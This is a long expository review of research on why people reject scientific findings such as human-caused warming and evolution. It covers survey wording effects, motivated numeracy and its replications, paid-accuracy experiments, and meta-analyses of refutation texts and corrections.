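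Other polls from 2026 give higher totals. Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,068 adults surveyed in April thought warming was mostly human-caused and 27% thought it was mostly natural. According to NCSE's summary of the survey, also titled *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), respondents were told to assume that warming is happening when they answered the question about causes. This probably led some people who doubted warming to choose one of the two main answers. In February, YouGov (2026) also found that 59% believed human activity was changing the climate, but it did not ask whether human activity was the main cause.

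In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 28% of evangelical Protestants and 29% of Latter-day Saints said human activity causes most of Earth's warming, the lowest shares among Christian groups (NCSE, *Majorities in all religious groups acknowledge Earth is warming, new survey shows*). Pew's researchers noted that the most sceptical religious groups are also largely Republican. Religion may therefore affect views on climate change less than views on evolution, and research that separates the effects of religion and politics supports this.

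### Wider disagreement among people who know more science

The partisan gap on climate change is wider among people with more education. In the March 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 63% of Democrats with no more than a high school diploma blamed human activity, compared with 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans the figure was about 20% at every level of education, so the gap grew from roughly 43 points to roughly 70. Republicans with a postgraduate degree were also more likely than the least educated Republicans to blame natural patterns (48% against 29%), which suggests that more education goes with a more definite rival explanation.

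Kahan and colleagues had described a similar pattern in 2012, in a sample of 1,540 Americans. They measured science comprehension with eight questions from a standard science quiz and a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and asked people how much risk climate change posed. On average, people with the highest scores were no more worried than people with the lowest, but concern rose with comprehension among people whose values inclined them to worry about climate change and fell among people whose values inclined them to dismiss it.

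Kahan found the same thing in a sample of 2,000 Americans in 2014, using a longer, 18-question test. This time he asked whether human activity was the main cause of warming. He estimated that, at average comprehension, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80% chance of saying yes and a conservative Republican less than 20%. For people one standard deviation above average, who score better than about 84% of the population, the figures were 90% and 13%. Political outlook also correlated with how risky people thought global warming was (−0.65), about as strongly as people's party correlated with their description of themselves as liberal or conservative (0.64).

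In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked for this pattern on six topics, using the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and described their religion as liberal, moderate or fundamentalist. The study measured knowledge by general education, whether the person had taken science at both high school and college, and a science quiz scored from 0 to 11. The table lists the measures associated with a significantly wider gap at the 1% level, which they adopted because they ran so many tests.

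| Topic (respondents) | Wider political gap with more | Wider religious gap with more |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution (2,058) | general education, science education, science literacy | general education, science education |
| Big Bang (2,058) | general education, science education | general education, science education |
| Stem cell research (985) | general education, science education, science literacy | general education, science literacy |
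| Climate change (141) | science education, science literacy | none |
| Nanotechnology (832) | none | none |
| Genetically modified foods (835) | none | none |

Some of the differences are large. Each step towards the conservative end of the scale lowered the odds of accepting human evolution, and among people who had taken science courses it lowered them by a further factor of 0.76. Over the six steps from extreme liberal to extreme conservative, this compounds to make the ratio between the two groups' odds about five times as large among people who had taken science courses.

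The evidence for the climate result is weaker because only 141 people answered all the relevant questions. The interaction between politics and science literacy accounted for about a tenth of the variation in concern that the other measures left unexplained. That would be a substantial effect, but estimates from so few people can easily be too high. The question also told respondents to assume that the climate was changing and asked only how much this concerned them. Religion made no clear difference to climate concern once Drummond and Fischhoff controlled for politics, whereas religion and politics both mattered for evolution.

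Genetically modified foods and nanotechnology have also caused controversy, but neither was a partisan dispute at the time of these surveys, and more knowledgeable people were no more divided about them than less knowledgeable people. So greater knowledge goes with greater division on topics where groups have already taken sides, but not in general. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest three possible reasons. Knowledgeable people may be better at defending what they want to believe, as theories of identity-protective cognition predict. They may be overconfident, and other surveys have found the same widening gap among people who merely think they know a lot about science. Or they may be more likely to know which side their group has taken.

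A simple model shows how the third reason could produce the pattern without any wish to protect an identity. In the model, people believe whatever they hear from their own side about climate change, and choose at random if they have heard nothing. Suppose that 20% of people who pay little attention have heard their side's view. Then 60% of the Democrats in this group accept human-caused warming, made up of the 20% who heard it from their side and half of the other 80%, who chose at random. By the same reasoning, 40% of the Republicans accept it. If 80% of people who follow science and politics closely have heard their side's view, acceptance in that group is 90% among Democrats and 10% among Republicans. The gap between the parties is therefore 20 points among people who pay little attention and 80 points among those who follow closely.

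Asking people what they read and watch would only partly separate motive from exposure, because people choose their sources. In the 2026 figures, Democrats with more education are closer to the scientific consensus, and Republicans with more education are no further from it than other Republicans. This pattern is less dramatic than talk of polarisation suggests. The theory that clever partisans argue themselves out of the evidence has to explain why the Republican figure stays level here but fell in Kahan's sample. Whatever the explanation, a panel of AI debate judges chosen for their scientific knowledge might disagree about climate change even more than a panel chosen at random.

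### What the evolution question measures

For decades, American researchers have asked people whether it is true or false that "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". In 2018, 49% said it was true, according to NCSE. In an international comparison based on surveys from various years, Japan had the highest share (78% in 2011), and only Russia (44% in 2003) came below the United States. These answers may reflect more than people's knowledge of science.

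In 2012, the General Social Survey gave half its respondents the usual true-or-false statement about evolution and the other half a version that began with "according to the theory of evolution". NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that 48% answered "true" to the usual statement and 72% to the other version. Crediting a statement about the Big Bang to astronomers similarly raised the share answering "true" from 39% to 60%. When Kahan tested the two evolution wordings, the share rose from 55% to 81% overall, according to the Cultural Cognition Project.

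Of every 100 people in the 2012 survey, 52 did not call the plain statement true. If everyone who would accept the plain statement would also accept the longer one, then 24 of the 52, nearly half, knew or guessed what the theory says about human origins but would not say it was true. The other 28 got even the longer version wrong or didn't answer, so ignorance accounts for some of the original result.

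This estimate is uncertain because people may have guessed, and because the longer question's opening words hint at the answer. It isn't hard to work out what a theory of evolution might say about earlier animals, and Kahan himself thinks the longer question may be too easy. The National Science Board, which oversees America's National Science Foundation, checked how well each version predicted people's results on nine other science questions in *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018). People who got the longer version right scored about 1.7 points higher on those questions than people who got it wrong. The difference was 1.1 points for the plain version and 1.0 for a version about elephants. This suggests that the plain version does reflect some scientific knowledge, but less than the longer one.

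The Board had left the question out of its 2010 report because, it said, the answers confused knowledge with belief (Physics Today, 2010). Critics objected, and later editions discussed the question again but did not count it towards people's science scores. Roos (2014), in *Measuring science or religion?*, supported keeping it out of the score. Roos analysed the quiz in the General Social Survey from 2006 to 2010 and found that the items on evolution and the Big Bang were better indicators of a religious outlook than of scientific knowledge.

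Kahan reached a similar conclusion by comparing answers from people at different levels of science comprehension. On a good test question, the chance of a correct answer should rise clearly with ability. For the plain evolution statement, it rose only from about 50% for someone near the bottom sixth of the population to 65% for someone near the top sixth, and among relatively religious people it did not rise at all. A person in the top 1% for comprehension had about a 79% chance of solving a difficult problem about how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive test, which almost nobody of average comprehension gets right. But a relatively religious person at that level had about a 23% chance, give or take 13 points, of calling the plain evolution statement true. When the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution", correct answers rose with comprehension among both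 religious and non-religious people. The plain statement is therefore a poor test of what religious people know about science, though the comparison can't show whether those who call it false actually believe it is false.

Kahan took the same approach to climate change. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Constructing an "Ordinary climate science intelligence" assessment*, he says he began most of the questions with "Climate scientists believe that". Kahan reports that, on questions worded this way, people with different politics disagree little about what climate science has established. If so, many Republicans who reject human-caused warming already know what climate scientists think, and they will learn nothing new from a message that only repeats it.

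### Knowledge still predicts acceptance

Kahan maintains that people's stated belief in evolution has no correlation with how well they understand it. Weisberg, Landrum and colleagues (2018), in *No Missing Link*, objected that earlier studies had mostly tested students or had not used a suitable test of evolutionary knowledge. In July 2016 they surveyed 1,100 adults chosen to resemble the American population. Their test had 17 questions on inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation, with a top score of 26. Each question was about what scientists think, so that people who rejected evolution could still show what they knew.

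In one survey, researchers measured acceptance of evolution by asking how animals and plants came to exist. Respondents could answer that God created them more or less in their current form, guided natural processes throughout, set up the laws of nature and then let them run, or had no part in it. Creation was chosen by 26%, compared with 38% in a Gallup poll from around that time that asked about humans.

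Average scores on the knowledge test were as follows:

- creation by God: 11.8
- natural processes guided by God throughout: 12.3
- natural processes set up by God and then left alone: 14.3
- entirely natural processes: 15.2

Each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing entirely natural processes over creation by 1.22, so four extra points roughly doubled them. Knowledge still predicted acceptance after Weisberg and colleagues accounted for religion and politics. Scores were generally low, with 68% of the sample below the 60% pass mark, which Weisberg and colleagues had lowered from a planned 70%.

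This contradicts the claim that knowledge makes no difference, but it conflicts less with Kahan's data than it seems to, because he measured general scientific ability and asked about humans, whereas Weisberg and colleagues tested knowledge of evolution and asked about animals and plants. They chose this wording partly to avoid reminding people of what evolution might mean for them personally. Ruth may readily accept that finches evolved, and her knowledge of natural selection could affect her answer more when the question is not about her own origins. Even in the General Social Survey data, where the question was about humans, Drummond and Fischhoff found that people with higher science literacy were more likely to accept evolution, after allowing for religion and politics, with the odds rising by about 11% for each extra point on the quiz. Average acceptance can therefore rise with science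 literacy even as the gap between liberals and conservatives widens.

However, average knowledge scores did not differ significantly between people who chose creation and people who thought God guided evolution throughout. Both groups' scores did differ from those of people who thought evolution happened without God. Someone like Ruth would most likely move first from creation to guided evolution. These results don't link that change to greater knowledge, so she may need permission from her church more than another biology lesson.

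Weisberg and colleagues conclude that knowledge influences Americans' views of evolution, but they measured both in the same survey, so the influence could also run the other way. Someone who rejects evolution, for example, may have avoided the subject since school. A statistical adjustment also cannot remove the whole effect of religion if the survey measures religion imperfectly. Weisberg and colleagues asked about attendance at services, prayer and the importance of religion, and acknowledged that these three questions may not capture everything. Two people who pray equally often may belong to churches with very different teachings on Genesis, and the stricter church might also discourage its members from learning about evolution. Knowledge would then predict acceptance partly because it indicates which church someone attends.

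### Climate scepticism in other countries

Conservatives are more sceptical of climate science than other people in the United States, but often not elsewhere. This suggests that conservative values don't by themselves make climate science hard to accept. In a sample of 5,323 people from 25 countries and territories, the correlation between right-wing politics and scepticism about human-caused climate change was 0.44 in the United States, 0.30 in Australia, 0.16 in Canada, 0.08 in Britain and −0.20 in India, where people on the right were, if anything, less sceptical. The average across all 25 was about 0.09.

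Four other measures produced similar results: whether people called themselves conservative, how far they valued individualism, how far they valued hierarchy, and whether they believed conspiracy theories about events such as the death of Princess Diana. The United States was the only country where all five measures predicted scepticism. In the other countries, about three-quarters of the correlations were not statistically significant. Ideology may still matter there, because with only about 200 people per country the survey could easily have missed weak correlations. But the average correlations there are small enough to show that the American pattern is unusual.

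American conservatives have not always resisted environmental science that implied a need for regulation. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer, and by 1978 the United States had moved to ban them from aerosols. Parts of the chemical industry and some politicians cast doubt on the science, but there was little sign of a popular movement against it. Replacing the gases was also comparatively cheap, so companies had less reason to pay for a long campaign against the evidence.

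The international correlations were stronger in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. This may be because businesses that depend on fossil fuels have spent more on spreading doubt there, or because climate policy threatens more people's jobs and habits. In either case, conservatives seem to need a reason beyond their conservatism to reject climate science, such as party leaders who treat it as the other side's cause or a large supply of arguments against it. A conservative in such a country might become sceptical because agreeing with the scientists would look disloyal, or because she keeps hearing from news sources she trusts that the scientists are wrong. Under either explanation, we would expect a strong link in the United States and a weak one in most other places, so we can't tell which is right by comparing countries.

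## Experiments on judging evidence against one's own side

Experiments can separate loyalty from exposure to one side's arguments better than surveys can, because researchers choose the evidence and can give the same material to people who disagree.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 48 Stanford undergraduates from a class survey of 151. Half supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and half opposed it and believed it did not. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side could consistently prefer the study that supported its view because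 of the method used.

Students first saw only a study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. Next they read about its method, critics' objections and the replies to them. They then rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, and again rated the change in their views. They repeated these steps for the other study.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and reported the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). The table gives average ratings from both experiments.

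| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

In the 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both thought more highly of the study that agreed with them. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence as stronger when it supports what one already thinks. The details of a study seem to have mattered more than its result. After seeing only the result of the study that found no deterrence, supporters said it had lowered their belief in deterrence by 0.9 points. After reading the study's details and objections to it, they said it had raised their belief by 0.7 points. The objections may have given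 them the respectable reason that Kunda thought people need before they can dismiss an unwelcome finding.

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence pushes opposing sides further apart. The evidence for this is much weaker, because it depends on students' own reports of how they had changed. A student who has just spent several minutes criticizing a study may feel surer of her view, and say so, even though she would answer the original question about the death penalty as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization on capital punishment in the changes people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after the experiment has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that a few people move from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence.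 Others move from a neutral view to a moderate one, which looks more like forming an opinion than hardening one.

The original experiment also had no control group, because everyone read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants to different combinations of studies, including two that agreed with each other. After adjusting for people's initial views and other characteristics, they estimated that each study finding no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each study finding deterrence raised liberals' belief by about 0.3. Support for the death penalty moved less, perhaps because people also have moral reasons for their position. Apparently someone can call a study poor and still learn from it, so a low rating is not good evidence that a person has resisted correction.

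### Reading a table of numbers

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations of public conflict over science. They used a question about which of two percentages is larger because it has a correct answer, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a study is convincing. If people disagree because they understand evidence poorly, those who are good with numbers should disagree less. If the cause is identity-protective cognition, they might disagree more.

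Participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin rash cream and judged whether people who used it were more likely to get better or worse than those who did not. The numbers below are made up for illustration, but they can mislead readers in the same way.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 210 | 90 |
| Did not use the cream | 80 | 20 |

The correct way to judge the cream is to compare the proportion of people who improved in each group. With the cream, 210 out of 300 people (70%) got better, while without it 80 out of 100 (80%) did, so people who used the cream did worse. Two tempting shortcuts wrongly make the cream look effective. One compares the 210 users who got better with the 90 who got worse, which ignores what happened to people without the cream. The other compares the 210 who improved with the cream to the 80 who improved without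 it, which ignores that three times as many people used the cream.

Other participants saw the same data presented as a study of gun control. The rows showed cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public and cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. With the numbers above, crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one. Swapping the column headings reversed the correct answer, so Kahan and colleagues could make the data support either side. Each of the 1,111 American adults saw only one of the four versions.

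A Democrat who favours gun control can take the shortcut with the table above, conclude that the ban worked, and stop there. A Republican who takes the same shortcut reaches an unwelcome conclusion, which gives him a reason to look again, but this helps only if he can work out the proportions.

Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. Even in the top half for numeracy, only 48% read the skin-cream table correctly. In the top tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun-control table correctly. Participants' politics made no clear difference to their answers about the cream. On gun control, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely, in a statistical model, to answer correctly when the correct answer fit their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate people, the difference was 25 points (±10).

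The next table gives the model's estimates of how many percentage points more likely highly numerate people were to read the gun-control data correctly than less numerate people were.

| | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

Being good with numbers clearly helped participants only when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. They inferred that highly numerate people accepted the shortcut when they liked its answer and did the harder calculation when they didn't. Participants can't have just picked their party's answer without looking at the data, because the less numerate would then have done as well as the highly numerate whenever that answer was correct.

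However, the claim that numeracy makes partisan bias worse is based on the 20-point difference between 45 and 25 points. The margin of error on that difference was 16 points, so the true increase could have been as small as 4 points.

### Replications of motivated numeracy

Later researchers have mostly failed to find that increase. There was some early argument about what counted as a fair test, and in 2017 a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project website questioned whether one reported failure was a convincing replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans data about immigration policy. They found that people's values again affected how they read the data, but highly numerate participants were no more polarized than others.

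Persson and colleagues (2021) registered their plans for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives the desired result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical article, lists their study among four that did not find the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then designed a test to address objections to the earlier replications. In a large probability sample of Americans, drawn at random from the population instead of from volunteers, they found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

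People do sometimes read numbers differently depending on whether they like the conclusion, as originally claimed, but this varies by topic. In an online experiment, 1,500 Republicans and Democrats interpreted numbers about COVID-19, including the effects of vaccines, masks and lockdowns. Researchers found no evidence of politically motivated reasoning among participants, whether or not they were highly numerate. The claim that people with more numerical ability are generally more biased has not held up.

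Higher cognitive ability may go with more bias on some hard questions. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were better overall at judging whether news was true, including news that contradicted their own position. On some individual topics, though, higher ability went with more bias, and bias was greater on complex topics than on simple ones. Results for single topics are more likely to arise by chance, so this pattern needs further testing.

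In surveys, Democrats and Republicans disagree most about climate change when they are educated. Motivated numeracy seemed to explain this well, but these replications cast doubt on that explanation. If numerical ability doesn't generally increase bias, a simpler explanation becomes more likely, such as educated people knowing better what their own side thinks.

### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

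Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that even if Democrats and Republicans read the same table differently, the standard experiments often can't show that political motives are responsible. Researchers can randomly assign what people read, but not their loyalties or their existing beliefs about gun control. These usually go together, so either could explain the difference.

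In the gun-control experiment, a participant with average politics and numeracy was about 26 percentage points (±12) more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that crime had risen under the ban than when it showed that crime had fallen. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, but suggested that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective. A quick reading of the table showing a rise made the ban look successful, which would have surprised these people and might have led them to check the numbers. If expectations can affect the whole sample this much, different expectations in the two parties could produce some of the partisan gap, even if nobody wanted a particular result.

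Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem by basing each piece of evidence on the participant's existing belief. In one question, participants learned that America had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then guessed the figure for 2016, giving a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a Republican guesses 60. A computer randomly chooses either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. The Republican reads a message saying that the answer is greater than 60 or less than 60, and estimates the chance that it came from True News.

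Say that before reading the message she thinks this chance is p. She hears "greater". True News would say this if the answer were above 60, which she considers 50% likely. Fake News would say it if the answer were below 60, which she also considers 50% likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(True News given "greater") = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p.

The message therefore gives her no reason to change her estimate, and neither would "less", whatever she believed about crime beforehand. This is true even if she gives her prior beliefs too much weight, because that would affect her response to both messages equally. If she trusts "greater" more than "less", something other than her prior belief must be responsible, and a likely cause is that she wants crime to have risen under a Democratic president.

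Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed answers from 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it favoured their party. The difference was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than messages that favoured their party but more than messages that went against it. A second experiment a year later confirmed the main findings.

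Participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones on the political topics, because their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they favoured. If someone guessed too high, a false message would tell them the answer was even higher, while a true message would tell them it was lower. On neutral topics, participants did not trust false messages more than true ones.

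The design works only if people's first guesses are the midpoints of their beliefs. A Republican who believed the answer was probably about 65 but wrote 60 would have good reason to trust a "greater" message. Thaler found similar results among people whose answers suggested beliefs evenly spread around their guess, and found no sign that people had deliberately misreported guesses to earn more money. Some participants may still have guessed hastily and then arrived at a more partisan view when the second screen made them think again. People spent equally long on welcome and unwelcome messages, which counts somewhat against this.

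This is the best evidence here that wishes affect judgement separately from prior beliefs. But the effect was modest, and wishes unrelated to group loyalty can also produce it. Participants gave more credit to messages saying they had done better than others on the quiz.

### Paying people for correct answers

Expressive responding can make partisans seem to disagree more than they do. Researchers can test for it by paying people for correct answers. If a Republican says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president but changes her answer when offered a dollar for being correct, she probably didn't firmly believe that it rose.

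Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. Republicans could make their party look good by understating the problems, and Democrats by overstating them. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were wrong in the direction that favored the respondent's party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Paying one or two dollars per correct answer cut the bias almost in half, to 6.1 points (34.8% minus 28.7%).

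In 2008 another group received no money, only a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking people to be as accurate as they could. Bias was 3.4 points in this group, compared with 3.8 among people who received payments and 9.9 among people who received neither. The estimates are imprecise, but the message seems to have reduced bias about as much as two dollars did. Mentioning President Bush in the questions appeared to halve the effect of both the message and the payments, although this difference could be due to chance.

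In the first experiment reported by Bullock, Gerber and colleagues in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), some respondents entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and more correct answers improved their chance of winning, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers fell by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, the researchers also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. They concluded that the parties' apparent disagreement about facts "may be more illusory than real", and that Americans often recognise how little they know about politics.

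Many people don't know the unemployment rate, so these results don't mean that half of partisans are lying. Without a reason to try, a Democrat may guess that unemployment is high because Republicans are in office. A payment might make her notice that this is a poor way to guess. Prior and colleagues count both this kind of guessing and deliberate cheering as "motivated responding", and their experiments don't show how much there was of each. The effect of paying for "don't know" answers suggests that much of the original gap came from people who knew they were guessing.

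Politically knowledgeable participants were the most biased, but this pattern disappeared when participants were paid or asked to be accurate. A survey of informed partisans can therefore exaggerate how much they disagree, because they are the people most likely to know both the correct answer and the one that helps their party.

Payments have had a similar effect on the table task. In a version of Kahan and colleagues' design, researchers paid a random group of participants to report what they really thought the data showed, and this group misread the data in favor of their own side less often. Some of the original gap on gun control may therefore have come from how people chose to answer rather than how they read the numbers.

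The gap that remains after payment could reflect sincere belief, or the payment may have been too small to outweigh the pleasure of supporting one's side. Thaler's participants could win a bonus for accuracy, but under the scoring rule, someone who thought a message was 50% likely to be true and said 60% to support their party would expect to lose only one point out of 75. Thaler had another reason to think the answers were sincere. Half of the participants could revise their guess about the original question after reading the message, and they were more likely to follow messages that favoured their party. If they had just wanted to make a political point, they could have made it in their first guess.

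Payments can also lead people to look up answers. In another online survey, payments improved answers about public spending on schools, apparently because people searched the internet, but had no effect on answers about earnings in different professions. Prior and colleagues limited the time for each question to make such searches difficult, and their results held when they excluded the people who had taken longest.

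Paying for correct answers would reveal even less about Ruth's view of human evolution. She knows which answer scientists would mark as correct and could give it for the money without believing it any more than before. Paid answers about economic statistics are easier to interpret because both parties mostly accept the official figures. When people reject the authority behind the answer key, their paid answers may show only what they think the researchers want.

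### Judging arguments

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) found that people's ratings of everyday arguments depended more on what they already believed than on the quality of the argument. One possible reason is that readers who already accept the conclusion can supply missing steps themselves, while those who reject it notice every gap. That could happen without any wish to protect a group, so the result doesn't settle whether motives are involved. It does mean that people's ratings are a poor measure of an argument's quality when they hold strong views about its conclusion.

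Professional training might help. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, asked 253 serving judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to interpret laws. The researchers kept each legal question the same but varied politically sensitive details of the case. In one problem, participants decided whether people had broken a littering law by leaving reusable water containers in a desert, and the researchers changed whom the water was for.

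Members of the public tended to reach different verdicts depending on whether those details suited their cultural values, but judges and lawyers did not. Law students were only a little less biased than the public. If skill in reasoning mainly helped people defend their own side, judges and lawyers should have been at least as divided as everyone else, since they construct arguments for a living.

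The judges were, however, divided along cultural lines on climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, much as the public was. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people's judgement only in legal reasoning. The protection probably comes from habits specific to the work, such as knowing which facts of a case are legally irrelevant. A climate scientist may have comparable habits for reading temperature records, but this experiment tested only legal problems.

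The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to become judges, so experience may not account for the whole result. Law students differed only slightly from the public, which suggests that choosing to study law doesn't by itself explain it. But lawyers who can set their politics aside may be more likely to stay in the profession or become judges, and some of the apparent benefit of experience would then come from selection. Testing the same people as students and again after years of practice would help to separate the effects of experience and selection.

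## Experiments with refutations and corrections

People in the death penalty experiments could rate an unwelcome study as poor and still learn from it. Correction experiments therefore measure what people believe after reading a message, as well as how they rate it.

### How refutations work

Here is a short refutation of a common misconception about climate change:

> The Earth is warming mainly because carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas slows the escape of heat into space. Some people mistakenly think the cause is a brighter Sun. Satellites have measured the Sun's output since 1978, and it has not risen over that time, although the Earth has warmed by more than half a degree Celsius. A brighter Sun would also have warmed the upper atmosphere, which has cooled.

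An ordinary explanatory text could give the same facts without mentioning the mistaken belief. The psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien developed the Knowledge Revision Components framework, or KReC, to explain why mentioning the belief helps. *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts* (Jheng, Catrysse and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework's three principles. A reader who blames the Sun for global warming recalls that idea just as she learns that it is wrong, so the mistaken and correct ideas are active in her mind at once (coactivation). This lets her connect them within one account of why the Earth is warming (integration). As she reads about the satellites and the upper atmosphere, the correct idea gains more connections and becomes more likely to come to mind when she next thinks about warming (competing activation).

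On this account, the old idea stays in memory. A bare statement that the Sun is not responsible should therefore be less effective than one with an explanation, because it gives the reader little to connect the correct idea to. The old idea can also regain strength if she keeps encountering it.

Kendeou and colleagues tested the framework by asking people to think aloud as they read and by timing their reading. Readers reported more conflict between ideas after the refutation and its explanation, and less once they reached a sentence stating the correct conclusion. They also read that sentence faster than readers of ordinary texts did. KReC predicts these results, but they show only which idea comes to mind easily. Ruth could learn to think of common ancestry as soon as anyone mentions human origins and still believe it is false.

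### The average effect

Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation with another text on the same scientific subject. They measured the advantage of refutations by Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score with refutation − average score with other text) / spread of scores,

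where the spread is the standard deviation. For accurate beliefs, g was 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation did better than about 64% of the people who read the other text, when with no advantage she would have done better than 50%. Refutations reduced inaccurate beliefs by a similar amount (0.38). These figures understate what a good text can teach, because the comparison group usually read correct information too.

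Danielson and colleagues describe the advantage of refutations as consistent because none of the 26 characteristics they examined reliably explained why some studies found larger effects than others. But the effects varied enough that, by their estimate, the result of a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.53, a considerable disadvantage, to 1.26, a very large advantage. Nobody has identified what makes refutations work better in some settings than in others.

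They had expected refutations to work less well on controversial topics, but found no reliable difference. The average effect for both kinds of topic was between 0.39 and 0.46 when measured by scores after reading, and between 0.40 and 0.44 when measured by changes in scores. This is weaker evidence about people like Ruth than it sounds. They classified topics by broad subject, and the controversial category included all of zoology, economics and cognitive psychology, so a text explaining that whales are not fish could count as controversial. More importantly, they compared topics and not readers. If one student in ten has something to lose by accepting evolution, a text that has no effect on those students can still have a sizeable average effect.

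Chan and Albarracín's (2023) *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* found that corrections had no statistically significant effect on average, and did worse on politically polarised issues. Butler and colleagues objected that the average mixed two different comparisons. Suppose that people who have never heard a false claim give it a 30% chance of being true, people who have heard it give it 60%, and people who have heard both the claim and a correction give it 40%. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 10 points higher than among people who never heard the claim. Averaging these as a gain of 20 and a loss of 10 gives a benefit of only 5 points, although the correction reversed two-thirds of the increase in belief.

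In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), Chan and Albarracín answered that combining different tests is the point of meta-analysis, and that they mainly wanted to learn what makes corrections more or less effective. They had also kept the two comparisons separate in their data, which allowed Butler and colleagues to reanalyse it. The 20 points are still the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether to issue a correction. The result on polarised issues is harder to interpret, because studies of those issues may also have differed in their messages or participants.

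An earlier meta-analysis of 52 samples, *Debunking*, found that corrections had large effects (1.14 to 1.33) but that much of the misinformation persisted (0.75 to 1.06). More of it persisted when people had thought up their own reasons to believe it. In many such experiments, people first hear the false claim in the laboratory and have held it for only a few minutes, whereas Ruth has had years to collect reasons.

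### Food purity and a refutation that provoked resistance

In *Identity and epistemic emotions during knowledge revision*, Trevors, Muis and colleagues (2016) looked for readers who react badly to refutations. They studied 120 undergraduates and chose the topic of genetically modified (GM) food, about which people hold many misconceptions, such as that producers use hormones to make it.

Trevors and colleagues first asked the students about their knowledge of GM food, their attitudes towards it and their concern for dietary purity. They used concern for purity as the measure of identity. One purity question was whether the students often considered how their food would affect them in the long run. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to read either a refutation or an ordinary explanatory text. Afterwards the students rated the emotions they had felt, took a short quiz and reported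 their attitudes again.

Students who cared more about dietary purity reported more confusion, anxiety and frustration, but only if they had read the refutation. They also criticised GM food more often in a later task and ended up more opposed to it than students who had read the other text (Fradera, 2016, *Why is it so hard to persuade people with facts?*). Their quiz scores were about as poor as everyone else's.

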